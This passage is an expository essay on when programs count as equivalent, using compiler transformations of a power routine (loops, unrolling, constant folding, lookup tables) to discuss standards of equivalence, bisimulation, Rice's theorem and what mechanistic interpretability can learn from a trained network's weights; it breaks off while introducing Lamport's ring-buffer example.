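# Equivalent programs: how one computation can be a loop, repeated code or a stored constant, and what that means for mechanistic explanation

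## Functions, algorithms, programs and neural networks

In the simplest sense, two computer programs are equivalent when they give the same output for every input in some stated set. Equivalent programs can still be very different inside. One may repeat a step in a loop, another may contain the same step written out many times, and a third may just return an answer that was calculated in advance and stored. Programmers rely on being able to choose among such versions daily, and philosophers have drawn conclusions about minds and brains from the fact that these differences are possible. They now also matter to researchers who try to explain trained neural networks by examining their internal parts.

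All of them face the question of what we learn by taking a program apart when different programs can behave the same way. Someone who finds a loop in a program has learned something about that program, but it is less clear whether they have also learned something about the behaviour or about the other programs that share it. Answering this requires distinctions that are often conflated in ordinary speech, starting with the difference between what a program computes and how it does so.

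### From function to implementation

A *function*, in the mathematical sense, is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition pairs (3, 4) with 7, and nothing in the pairing indicates how anyone gets from the one to the other. Two programs that both add correctly below a million may part ways above it, so a claim that they compute the same function needs a stated *domain*, the set of inputs over which the comparison runs. (Biologists and engineers also use "function" for what a thing is for, as when they give pumping blood as the function of the heart. That is a different idea, and "role" or "purpose" is a safer word for it.)

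An *algorithm* is a step-by-step method for computing a function, described without the details of any language or machine. The column method taught in school is an algorithm for addition. You add the digits in each column, starting from the right, and carry when a sum exceeds 9. Counting up from the first number as many times as the second number is a different algorithm for the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes five conditions set out by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. An algorithm must stop after finitely many steps, and each step must be precisely specified. It has inputs (possibly none) and outputs, and its operations must be basic enough for a person to do them exactly with pencil and paper. Knuth's list is a useful guide, but computer scientists and philosophers still have no agreed definition of an algorithm.

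A *program* is a specific piece of code that a machine can run. The same algorithm can be written in C, Java or Python, and two people who write it in Python will probably produce different code.

An *implementation* is a particular program, circuit or physical system that carries out something more abstract, and it helps to specify what that is. A calculator that adds by counting and one that adds by columns both implement the function of addition, but only the second implements the column algorithm. The word also covers two different kinds of thing. A page of Python implements an algorithm by spelling out a more general description, while the electrical activity of a chip implements it by physically carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* similarly distinguishes the mathematical study of computation, which can mostly ignore physical machinery,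 from the concrete computation of computers and brains.

Many algorithms can solve the same problem, many programs can express the same algorithm, and many machines can run the same program. At each of these levels, a person or an automatic process has to choose one.

### What a compiler does

Programmers mostly write in languages that people can read but processors cannot execute. The text they write is called *source code*. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code into *machine code*, the instructions for a particular kind of processor. It usually does this by way of assembly code, a low-level notation for those instructions. A file of machine code is commonly called a binary. Processor families have different sets of instructions, so the same source code compiles to different machine code for a phone and for a desktop computer.

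Even for a single processor, the machine code need not resemble the source. The chapter *General principles* in the draft C++ standard defines a program's meaning by describing how an imaginary "abstract machine" would run it, but compilers do not have to copy that machine's structure. They only have to preserve the program's *observable behaviour*: the data in its files when it ends, its exchanges with the user, and its accesses to memory that the programmer has specially marked. Observable behaviour does not include running time or the order of ordinary internal steps. Programmers call this requirement the "as-if" rule, because the compiled program only has to behave as if the compiler had followed the source.

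Compilers use this licence heavily, for instance by unrolling loops or computing constant expressions ahead of time. According to *Debugging Options*, part of the manual for the widely used GCC compilers, a variable in the source may not exist at all in the optimised program. Some statements never run, because they compute constant results or their values are already available, and others run in a different place because the compiler has moved them out of a loop. At higher optimisation settings, according to GCC's *Optimization Levels*, the compiler makes more sweeping transformations aimed at faster and more compact code. The same source text and compiler can therefore yield several quite different machine programs.

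### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr gave the best-known scheme for sorting descriptions of such systems. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The first, computational theory, covers what problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. The second, representation and algorithm, covers how the device encodes its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The third, hardware implementation, covers how physical parts realise that representation and algorithm.

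Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. At the top level, it adds rather than multiplies, because addition is the operation that meets people's expectations of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order in which goods reach the cashier should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. At the middle level, the register uses decimal digits and the carrying rule. At the bottom level, it has wires and transistors, though a child adding with a pencil may be following the same algorithm on different hardware. Marr also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which runs a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

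Marr's top level includes a function, as defined above, and the reason for computing that function in particular. His middle level includes a representation, or way of writing things down, as well as an algorithm, which is usually specific to one representation. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice affects which operations are easy. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is much harder in Roman numerals than in either.

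### Neural networks

A *neural network* is a system of many simple units arranged in *layers*. Each unit holds a number, its *activation*. The first layer receives the input in numerical form, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and each later layer computes its activations from those before it. In the simplest design, if the activations in the previous layer are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, a unit's own activation is

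f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b).

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are *weights*, one for each incoming connection. The earlier unit excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The number b is a constant offset, and f is a fixed, simple rule, often "replace negative values with zero". The weights and offsets are the network's *parameters*. In a finished network, they stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input.

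Today's language models are neural networks with a more elaborate design called the transformer. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

People choose a network's *architecture*, meaning the number of layers, the kinds of unit and the pattern of connections, but training sets the weights. Training starts with more or less random weights, measures how badly the network does on examples, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats the measurement and adjustment an enormous number of times. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design this training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand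 the mechanisms it produces.

### Mechanistic interpretability and circuits

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to uncover those mechanisms in order to explain how trained networks work (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). According to Sharkey and colleagues, earlier work on explaining AI focused on why a model made one particular decision, whereas mechanistic interpretability focuses on how the model solves a whole class of problems. They define success as being able to use knowledge of the mechanism to predict the model's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the model.

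Bereska and Gavves (2024), in a passage quoted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), give the most ambitious version of the aim, which is to specify the network's computation completely, perhaps in a form "as explicit as pseudocode". Pseudocode is an informal notation that programmers use to write algorithms for one another. In the terms defined above, the hope is to go from an implementation to an algorithm.

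To do that, researchers need parts they can name. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a single unit corresponds to a feature, such as the units in image-recognition networks that respond to curves, dog heads or cars. Often no single unit corresponds to a feature, and one unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers then look for combinations of units, which they describe as directions in the space of all possible activations.

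A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections that, according to some researcher, produces a particular behaviour. In an image network, for example, a car detector can receive input from a window detector and a wheel detector, through weights arranged so that windows above wheels excite it. The three detectors and the weights that connect them form a small circuit.

More formal definitions of a circuit start from the network's computational graph, a diagram in which every operation is a node and every flow of information is an arrow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this diagram, whose nodes may be components of the network or features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also requires the subgraph to implement a specific algorithmic function, and adds that researchers look for the smallest one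 responsible for the behaviour. Any set of nodes and arrows in the diagram is a subgraph, so finding one is trivial, but the claim that a particular subgraph produces the network's behaviour needs evidence.

### Weights as a compiled program

Much of this vocabulary rests on a comparison between networks and compiled software. Its standard statement is an informal note of June 2022 by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likened the field to reverse engineering, the practice of working out what a program does from its binary alone, and matched the two sides piece by piece:

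| Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs it | Architecture |
| Contents of memory while it runs | Activations |
| Variable, or place in memory | Unit, or direction in activation space |

Olah credits earlier work by Chelsea Voss and colleagues for the idea that parameters resemble binary instructions, and his note adds a reason to take the comparison seriously. A picture of a hundred black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, more than 10³⁰, so going through the answers one at a time will never be a way to understand a network that classifies such pictures. Reverse engineers cope with the same difficulty in large programs because the code, like a network's parameters, is a finite description, and is vastly shorter than a list of all the cases it covers.

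A reader learns very little from a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and a binary lacks the names that programmers give their variables. Olah argues that a weight is similarly meaningless until one knows what the activations at its two ends represent. Dividing the activations into pieces that a person can understand separately is therefore arguably the central task of the field.

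A conventional program begins as a goal, becomes source code and then becomes a binary. Training goes directly from the goal to the parameters, with "never anything like source code in the middle", as Olah says in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Olah sees the task as producing that missing source code. Engineers who reconstruct a conventional program from its binary can sometimes check their work against the original source code. Researchers can't do this for a trained network, because nobody ever wrote source code for it. Their pseudocode is a new description of the network, and they have to judge it by how well it fits the network.

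### Mechanistic explanation and bottom-up analysis

Philosophers of science used the word "mechanistic" before it was applied to neural networks, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents the study of networks as a continuation of their work. A *mechanistic explanation* accounts for what a system does by its parts, their activities and their organisation. Philosophers have defined a mechanism in many ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the most widely accepted definition is deliberately minimal. It requires only parts that act and interact, arranged so that they produce the phenomenon being explained.

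The greenhouse effect fits the pattern. Its parts are the sun, the Earth and the gases of the atmosphere. The sun radiates visible and ultraviolet light, which passes through the air and warms the Earth. The Earth radiates infrared, which certain gases absorb. Their organisation also matters, since the gases trap heat only because they surround the planet. The weight of a pile of sand, by contrast, is the sum of the weights of its grains, however they are arranged.

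Two points from this literature also apply to programs and networks. A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, so what belongs to it depends on which behaviour we want to explain. And according to the philosopher James Woodward, a good model of a mechanism shows how the output would change if someone altered a part or its input, which a list of components alone doesn't show.

*Bottom-up analysis* starts from low-level parts, such as transistors, neurons or weights, and works toward a description of the algorithm or function. In research on neural networks, it usually takes the form Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into components, hypothesize what each component does and how they interact, and test those hypotheses. When a hypothesis fails, they revise it or change how they divided the network. The alternative is to start with a concept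 the network might use and search for components that correspond to it.

Mechanistic explanation is a kind of result, and bottom-up analysis is only one direction of work that can lead to it. A researcher who first guesses the algorithm and then looks for the parts that carry it out may well end up with a mechanistic explanation too.

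## How a compiler turns a loop into repeated code or a constant

Raising a number to a whole-number power is a small enough job to program in several ways and compare them line by line. The five programs below are in Python. The line `r = r * x` means "multiply r by x and store the result back in r", and `def` introduces a named routine with its inputs in brackets. (Programmers usually call a routine a function, but here that word is reserved for the mathematical kind.)

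```
# A: loop
def power(x, n):
    r = 1
    for i in range(n):
        r = r * x
    return r

# B: unrolled for n = 4
def power4(x):
    r = 1
    r = r * x
    r = r * x
    r = r * x
    r = r * x
    return r

# C: squaring
def power4(x):
    y = x * x
    return y * y

# D: lookup table for x from 0 to 9
TABLE = [0, 1, 16, 81, 256, 625, 1296, 2401, 4096, 6561]
def power4(x):
    return TABLE[x]

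# E: constant for x = 3, n = 4
def answer():
    return 81
```

If x is 3 and n is 4, the value of r in program A goes from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and then 81. B performs the same multiplications without a loop. C squares x and then squares the result. D looks up its answer in a list, and E always returns the same answer.

| Version | Inputs it handles | Multiplications at run time | Branches | Code size | Variables that survive |
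|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loop | any x, any whole n from 0 up | n | n + 1 checks for whether to go round again | short, and the same for every n | x, n, r, i |
| B: unrolled | any x, n = 4 | 4 | none | one line per multiplication | x, r |
| C: squaring | any x, n = 4 | 2 | none | two lines | x, y |
| D: table | x from 0 to 9, n = 4 | 0 | none, or one if it checks the range of x | one lookup and ten stored numbers | x |
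| E: constant | x = 3, n = 4 | 0 | none | one stored number | none |

Programs further down the table do less work when they run, but mostly they also handle fewer inputs, because each specialisation narrows the domain. If an input is a pair (x, n), A accepts every pair in which n is a whole number from 0 up, B and C accept the pairs in which n is 4, D accepts ten pairs and E accepts one. The five programs agree only on (3, 4), the one pair they all accept. A and E are therefore equivalent on that pair, but not on a domain that also includes (2, 4), which E doesn't accept.

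A specialised program may fail without warning outside its domain. For example, Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so D returns 6561 when x is −1, although the right answer is 1.

### Unrolling a loop

*Code Improvement*, a set of compiler course notes from Loyola Marymount University, gives two tests for any such change. The change should be safe, meaning the new code does the same thing as the old, and profitable, meaning the new code is smaller or faster. A safe change is legal even if it isn't profitable.

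*Loop unrolling* replaces a loop with copies of its body, one for each pass. A compiler can fully unroll program A if it can determine before the program runs that n will be 4. It writes the line `r = r * x` four times and deletes the counter and the checks, which gives program B. The multiplications happen in the same order on the same values, so the results are identical, including any rounding, and only the running time and code size change.

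If n is unknown, the compiler can still unroll the loop partially. It puts four copies of the multiplication inside the loop, so each pass does the work of four, and adds code after the loop for any left over. With n = 10, the program runs the loop twice, then does the last two multiplications separately. Both kinds of unrolling save work updating and checking the counter, but Aalto University's *Compiler Optimization Techniques* warns that too much unrolling bloats the code, which can use up memory and slow the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory.

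### Folding constants

*Constant folding* computes an expression before the program runs and stores only the result. Aalto University gives the example of 2 + 3 * 4, which a compiler can replace with 14. Its companion, constant propagation, replaces a variable with its value wherever the compiler can work that value out, and this often creates new expressions to fold. Together with unrolling, these two techniques reduce `power(3, 4)` to program E:

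1. Unrolling gives r = 1, followed by four lines that each multiply r by 3.
2. Propagation turns the first of those lines into r = 1 * 3, and folding turns that into r = 3. The same two steps turn the next three lines into r = 9, r = 27 and r = 81.
3. The final line becomes `return 81`. Nothing uses r any more, so the compiler deletes it.

Folding is legal when every value in the expression is available at compile time and evaluating the expression then gives the same result as evaluating it at run time. The compiler therefore has to follow the number sizes and rounding rules of the machine that will run the program. It also can't fold operations that do more than produce a value, such as printing a line or reading a file.

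### Regrouping and rounding

Turning B into C relies on ((x · x) · x) · x being equal to (x · x) · (x · x), which is true in ordinary arithmetic but not always on a computer. Computers usually store decimals as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and x is 1.12. Both programs first compute 1.12 × 1.12 = 1.2544, which rounds to 1.25. B then multiplies by 1.12 twice more, rounding each time, and gets 1.40 and then 1.57. C squares 1.25 and gets 1.5625, which rounds to 1.56.

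For this reason, compilers generally regroup floating-point arithmetic only when the programmer has explicitly allowed it, as Rocha, Petoumenos and colleagues (2022) note in *Loop Rolling for Code Size Reduction*. Regrouping can also cause problems with whole numbers. An example from Loyola Marymount University uses a number type in the Swift language that goes up to 127. With this type, 70 + (80 − 30) gives 120, but (70 + 80) − 30 halts the program because the intermediate result, 150, is too large.

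Compilers rarely make much bigger changes than this to how a program solves its problem. According to the same notes, finding a better algorithm is the programmer's job, and few compilers, if any, can turn bubblesort into quicksort, a much faster sorting method.

### Partial evaluation

Unrolling and folding are both part of a broader technique called *partial evaluation*. A partial evaluator takes a program and some of its inputs, does all the work that depends only on those inputs, and outputs a new program that does the rest. If p is the original program, s the inputs available now and d the inputs that will arrive later, then the new program pₛ has to satisfy

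pₛ(d) = p(s, d) for every d.

Given program A and n = 4, the evaluator can run the loop's counter and checks, because they depend only on n. The multiplications depend on x, so it writes them into the new program, and the result is B. If it also has x = 3, it can run everything, and the result is E. If it has x = 3 but not n, it can only replace x with 3, and the loop has to stay because the number of passes is unknown.

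The conditions for legality are the same as for constant folding. But an evaluator that runs loops in advance will never finish if one of them is infinite, and with n equal to a million it would write out a million multiplications. Practical systems therefore limit how much they unroll.

### Why a full table explodes

To build program D, someone runs A on ten inputs and saves the answers in a table. In principle, this works for any program that has a finite domain, always finishes and gives answers that depend only on the input (and not, say, on the time of day). But the table can get very large, because it needs an entry for each of the 2ᵇ values that a b-bit input can take. A full table has 256 entries for 8 bits, 65,536 for 16 bits and about 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

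The fourth power of a 32-bit number can be 128 bits (16 bytes) long, so a complete table of fourth powers for 32-bit numbers would take up about 69 gigabytes. It would replace the two multiplications in program C. If the table also had to cover every 32-bit value of n, it would need 2⁶⁴ entries (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), far more than any single computer could store. D is practical only because its domain is small. A program that handles a large domain has to get most of its answers without a table, whether or not looking up an answer counts as computing it.

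### Different sources, same instruction

A compiler can also turn different source programs into the same machine code. Godbolt (2025), in *You can't fool the optimiser*, compiled four routines that add two whole numbers, most of them deliberately roundabout. One used a loop that counted up, and another was recursive, meaning it called itself. The compiler turned all four into the same single `add` instruction.

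Compilers first translate source code into a simplified internal notation, called an intermediate representation, and then rewrite different patterns into one standard form, so the compiler did not need a list of odd ways to add. The counting loop became "increment y by x, then return y", which is equivalent to returning x + y. Godbolt explains that the four routines were identical by the time the compiler chose machine instructions.

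Someone who finds that `add` instruction in a binary can be sure that the routine adds and that this machine does it in one step, but they can't tell from the instruction whether the programmer wrote a plus sign or a loop.

### Rolling repeated code back into loops

Unrolling leaves more evidence of the original loop, because the copies of its body are still there. Several groups have tried to turn these copies back into loops, which they call *rerolling*. LLVM, the compiler project behind the C and C++ compiler Clang, has included a reroller since 2013, but it handles only partially unrolled loops. Rocha and colleagues built a more general tool, RoLAG, which also works on straight-line code with no loop.

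RoLAG starts from instructions that probably belong to a repeated pattern, such as several calls to the same routine. It traces each instruction back to the values it uses and lines up the results. Where the values are the same, or follow a simple rule such as 0, 16, 32, 48, 64, one line inside a loop can produce them all. RoLAG can also handle chains in which each step uses the result of the one before, as in program B. It then checks that the instructions can move into a loop without changing what the program does, builds the loop, and keeps the loop only if it estimates that the code will be smaller.

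One test of RoLAG used a standard suite of 151 small programs, with all the inner loops unrolled eight times. RoLAG rerolled 84 loops, compared with 38 for LLVM's own tool. With its rules for recognising special patterns disabled, it rerolled 19. RoLAG reduced code size by 23.4% on average, whereas restoring the original loops would have reduced it by 55.5%. Many of the failures involved loops with branches inside them, which RoLAG does not support. In other cases, the compiler had optimised the copies after unrolling them, so they no longer matched.

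*Loop Rerolling for Hardware Decompilation* (Sisco, Balkind and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem for computer chips. Engineers describe a chip in a language that has loops, and software translates the description into a *netlist*, a graph of wires and logic gates. The translation unrolls every loop, so the netlist has none. For example, a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers contains the same small group of gates four times, with each group passing its carry to the next.

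Their tool writes the netlist as a list of operations and searches for stretches that repeat one after another, ignoring wire names. For each candidate, it drafts a loop with gaps and uses an automatic solver to fill them so that the loop is provably equivalent to the original gates. It recovered loops in 52 of 53 netlists. The exception was a unit for adding and subtracting floating-point numbers, whose larger versions exceeded the one-hour time limit.

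But the recovered loops sometimes differed from those the engineers had written. The tool recovered recursive code as ordinary loops, and nested loops as single loops with larger bodies. It also found loops in designs whose source had none, either because the engineer had written out the repetition by hand or because the translation had expanded one operation into many similar gates. The adder's source had a loop that ran N times, for any N, but the recovered loop always ran 4 times, so it covered only the case N = 4.

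Something similar would happen with the power programs. Program B rolls up into a loop that multiplies by x four times. Program C can become a loop that starts with r equal to x and replaces r with r * r twice. This loop correctly computes x⁴, but one more pass gives x⁸, whereas one more pass of program A gives x⁵. Program E has no repeated steps to roll up. The number 81 is 3⁴, but it is also 9² and (−3)⁴, and the code does not show which of these the programmer intended.

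### What a debugger can still find

To find faults in a program, programmers often use a *debugger*, which pauses the program and displays its variables by name. The debugger relies on *debug information*, which the compiler produces to connect the machine code to the source. One measure of what optimisation destroys is how much of the source a debugger can still show. Researchers usually compare the compilers' standard optimisation levels, which run from O0 (almost no optimisation) to O3 (the most aggressive).

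A debugger may be unable to show a variable's value because the value is gone, or because the compiler failed to record how to recover it. *Where Did My Variable Go?* (Assaiante and Di Luna, 2022) gives an example of the second case. GCC folded away a variable that was always zero, and the debugger reported it as "optimised out", although the debug information could have recorded the zero. Moving one assignment elsewhere in the source made the value visible without changing the machine code.

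*Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information* (Stinnett and Kell, 2024) describes how debug information can preserve computation that the compiler has deleted from the program. For instance, a variable that no longer exists in the running program may equal a quarter of the difference between two numbers that do. The compiler can record that formula for the debugger to evaluate. But the standard format cannot represent branches that the compiler has removed.

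Estimates of the total loss depend heavily on what researchers count. *Debugging Debugging Information using Dynamic Call Trees* (Stinnett and Kell, 2026) summarises the results for O2 and O3. An earlier study by Assaiante and Di Luna's group, which tested 5,000 artificial programs, found that variables were available at 15% to 25% of the theoretical maximum. Stinnett and Kell consider that maximum unattainable, partly because it includes places where a variable does not yet have a value. Measured against a more realistic standard, the typical variable was available 50% to 67% of the time.

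The figures also depend on whether the programs are real or artificial, as Assaiante, Di Biasio and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Threading the Needle of Debuggable Optimized Binaries*. The same team posted measurements of real programs to LLVM's forum, in *Constructing Debug-Friendly Optimization Pipelines from Individual Pass Evaluation*. With Clang at O2, a debugger could stop at 61% of the source lines it could reach without optimisation. On those lines, it could display 78% of the variables. Multiplying the two gives an overall score of 48%.

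The team also turned off optimisations one at a time to see which lowered the overall score most. At O3 it was *inlining*, which replaces a call to a routine with a copy of the routine's code. Turning off inlining improved the score by 12.8% on average, while turning off loop unrolling improved it by only 1.8%. The small effect of unrolling seems plausible given the table of power programs, where unrolling removes the counter but leaves x and r in place.

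In principle, the compiler could avoid all of this loss by keeping a complete unoptimised copy of the program for the debugger to use. Stinnett and Kell make this point in the 2026 paper, and *RFC: Dynamic Debugging for C++*, a proposal to the LLVM project, describes roughly this approach. But making the copy requires the source code, so this doesn't help someone who has only the optimised binary.

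### How far the settings change a binary

Security analysts are often in that position. They may want to know whether a binary contains code with a known flaw, or whether two pieces of malware come from the same source, so they need ways to recognise the same program after different compilers have processed it.

In *What Makes the Best Decomposition?*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a compiler can change a program. They compiled 51 projects with 17 compiler versions, six optimisation settings and four types of processor, producing 100,768 binaries. With GCC, the average binary had about 430 routines at O0 and 300 at O3, mainly because of inlining. The pattern of calls between routines also changed. Binaries compiled at O3 tended to have fewer routines than those at O2 but more calls, because copying a routine into several places also copies the calls it makes. Tools that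 use the pattern of calls to recognise reused code therefore worked less well when the binaries being compared were compiled with different settings.

Ren, Ho and colleagues (2021) report in *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference* that the standard setting O3 turns on less than 48% of the available options in both GCC and LLVM. They built a tool to search for the combinations of options that would change a binary the most. The combinations it found made the measured difference 18% larger on average than LLVM's O3 did, and 60% larger in the most extreme case. Leading tools for comparing binaries became much less accurate on the resulting code.

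Two compilers can also produce programs that run at different speeds, even at the same optimization setting. *The Unseen Delta* (2026) compared recent versions of GCC and Clang at O3 and found that running times differed by more than 5% for 27 of 54 test programs.

Still, enough traces of the original program remain for some comparisons to work. One compiler may unroll a loop where another keeps it compact, so David, Partush and Yahav (2017), in *Similarity of Binaries through Re-optimization*, run the two binaries being compared through the same optimiser. This removes many of the differences, much as the four addition routines ended up as one. It can reveal that two binaries do the same thing without recovering the source code of either.

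A binary also contains evidence of how the compiler produced it. Hu and Gu (2026), in *Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications*, trained a tool to identify the optimisation level from the machine code alone. It was right 93.0% of the time on controlled test data and 81.9% on real-world data. They applied it to 21,972 code libraries from popular Android apps and found that 30.5% had been compiled at a low optimisation level. These libraries worked correctly, and the only outward sign was that they ran more slowly than necessary.

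## When two programs count as the same algorithm

One of the slow Android libraries is "the same" as a well-optimised copy if we compare only their outputs, but not if we also compare their running times. Many disputes about programs depend on a choice like this. A standard of sameness amounts to a set of tests, and two programs are the same by that standard if no test in the set tells them apart. A *fine* standard has more tests than a *coarse* one, so it distinguishes more programs.

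### Six standards, from coarse to fine

For each standard, the last column of this table gives two programs that it treats as different but all the standards above it treat as the same. Of the power programs, A is the loop, B the unrolled code, C the squaring version, D the lookup table and E the stored constant.

| Standard | Two programs are the same if | Example of a pair it separates |
|---|---|---|
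| Same outputs on a limited domain | they agree on every input in a stated set, here just (3, 4) | E and a program that returns 80 |
| Same outputs on all inputs | they agree on every input there is | A and E |
| Same behaviour inside any larger program | swapping one for the other never changes what a larger program does | C and a copy of C that also adds 1 to a shared tally |
| Matching step by step | each step of one has a matching step in the other | B and C |
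| Same states and transitions | they have the same possible states and the same rule for moving between them | B and a copy that calls its variable `total` instead of `r` |
| Same text | they consist of the same instructions in the same order | B and a copy with one line written `r = x * r` |

"Same outputs on all inputs" also has to cover programs that never finish. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* calls two programs functionally equivalent if, for every input, either both finish with the same result or neither finishes.

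Computer scientists call two routines *contextually equivalent* if replacing one with the other never changes the result of any larger program. For routines that only turn numbers into numbers, this test is no stricter than comparing their outputs. It matters when a routine also prints something or changes memory that other code reads.

The usual way to make step-by-step matching exact is *bisimulation*. It pairs the states of one program with the states of the other, where a state includes the values of the variables and the current place in the code. The two starting states must form a pair. From any pair, whatever visible step one program can take, the other must be able to take a step that looks the same, and the resulting states must form a pair too. If only multiplications are visible, A with n = 4 matches B, because we can pair states that have the same x, the same r and the same number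 of multiplications still to do. If the loop's checks of its counter are also visible, the match fails. (Bisimulation is finer than contextual equivalence only if the visible steps include everything a larger program could detect.)

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, call two programs "behaviorally equivalent" if they have the same states, starting states and transitions. This standard is so strict that even renaming a variable violates it, but it ignores what happens within a step. Their example is a tree of 63 yes-or-no values with 64 stored answers at the tips. One program starts at the root and uses each value to choose the next branch, so it reads six values and then one answer. Another reads all 63 values and has a separate rule for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations. If the whole computation counts as a single step, the two programs have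 identical states and transitions, and Blass and colleagues accept that, described this way, the programs express the same algorithm. Anyone who wants to account for the extra reading can write the programs so that their states record it.

### Three tests on the power programs

All five programs give 81 for x = 3 and n = 4. We can tell them apart by changing the input, an intermediate value during the run, or a part of the program.

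| Program | New input: n = 5 | x² replaced by its value from a run on x = 2 | A multiplication changed to an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: loop | 243 | 36 | 13 |
| B: unrolled | 81 | 36 | 54 (second multiplication only) |
| C: squaring | 81 | 16 | 18 (second multiplication only) |
| D: table | 81 | no x² to replace | no multiplication to change |
| E: constant | 81 | no x² to replace | no multiplication to change |

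Only A, the general program, takes n as an input, so only its output can change with the exponent. The four specialised programs still return 81, so changing n doesn't distinguish them from one another. Changing x to 2 would distinguish E, which would still return 81 while the others returned 16.

The middle test is an *interchange intervention*, which replaces an intermediate value in one run with the value it took in a run on another input. We run the program on x = 2 and record x², which is 4. Then we run it on x = 3, replace x² with 4 and let the program continue. In A and B, x² is the value of r after two multiplications. The remaining two multiplications use x = 3, so the result is 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. In C, x² is the value of y after one multiplication. The last line uses only y, so the result is 4 × 4 = 16, the program's normal output for x = 2. D and E never compute x².

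This test shows how a program uses its intermediate results. It can't distinguish A from B, because they compute the same values in the same order. To use it, we also have to decide which value in one program corresponds to which value in another. The choice is obvious for x², but A and B also compute x³ on the way to the answer, and x³ has no counterpart in C. When researchers apply the test to a trained network, they have to propose a correspondence themselves, and they score how often the swaps have the effect it predicts.

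Editing the code does distinguish A from B. A has only one multiplication, which runs four times, so changing it to an addition gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13. Changing only the second multiplication in B to an addition makes r go from 1 to 3, 6, 18 and 54. B would need the same edit in all four places to return 13. A and B therefore carry out the same algorithm for n = 4 if an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate results, but different algorithms if it is an arrangement of parts that someone could change or damage separately.

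### What a computer can check

No program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they give the same outputs on all inputs. To see why, take any program H, and write a program F that runs H, ignores its result and then returns x⁴. F is equivalent to C if H eventually finishes, and never returns anything if H runs for ever. A program that could always determine whether F and C are equivalent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

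*Rice's theorem* generalises this result. It covers any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, such as whether the program ever returns 7. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no general procedure can determine which programs have it.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics derives the theorem from the logician Stephen Kleene's proof that any automatic method of rewriting programs leaves at least one program computing the same function as before. Suppose a tool could detect some property of this kind, which program P has and program Q lacks. We could use the tool to replace every program that has the property with Q, and every program that lacks it with P. This rewriting would always change whether a program has the property, so it would always change the function the program computes. That contradicts Kleene's result, so the tool can't exist.

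The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but many pairs are easy to compare. If the domain is finite and both programs always finish, we can run them on every input. Ten runs of each are enough to show that C and D agree on x from 0 to 9. For programs this short, we could also check all 4.3 billion 32-bit values of x. Checking every pair of 32-bit values for x and n would take almost 600 years at a billion pairs a second.

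Compiler engineers can often prove that one particular compilation is correct without running all the inputs. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed this approach, called *translation validation*, in 1998. A separate checker takes one source program and the code the compiler produced from it, and tries to prove that they agree. This avoids having to prove that the compiler handles every program correctly. The proof is simple for A with n = 4 and B, because r starts at 1 in both, and if the values agree before a multiplication, they agree after it. Because of Rice's theorem, a reliable checker for programs in general will sometimes fail to reach an answer.

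Finer standards of equivalence can be easier to check. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes simplified programs called Yanov schemes, which count as equivalent if they can carry out the same sequences of operations. An automatic procedure can always determine whether two Yanov schemes are equivalent, because it never has to check whether different operations lead to the same result.

### One buffer, two programs

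Computer scientists have disagreed about whether two programs are the same algorithm even when they agreed on how the programs worked. In *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lamport (1994) compared two programs for a *ring buffer*, a queue with N storage slots arranged in a circle. Values enter the queue one at a time and leave in the same order.

The first program has two processes that run side by side. A receiver counts arrivals in a variable p, and a sender counts departures in a variable g. The receiver can accept a value unless the buffer is full (p − g = N), and the sender can release one unless the buffer is empty (p − g = 0).

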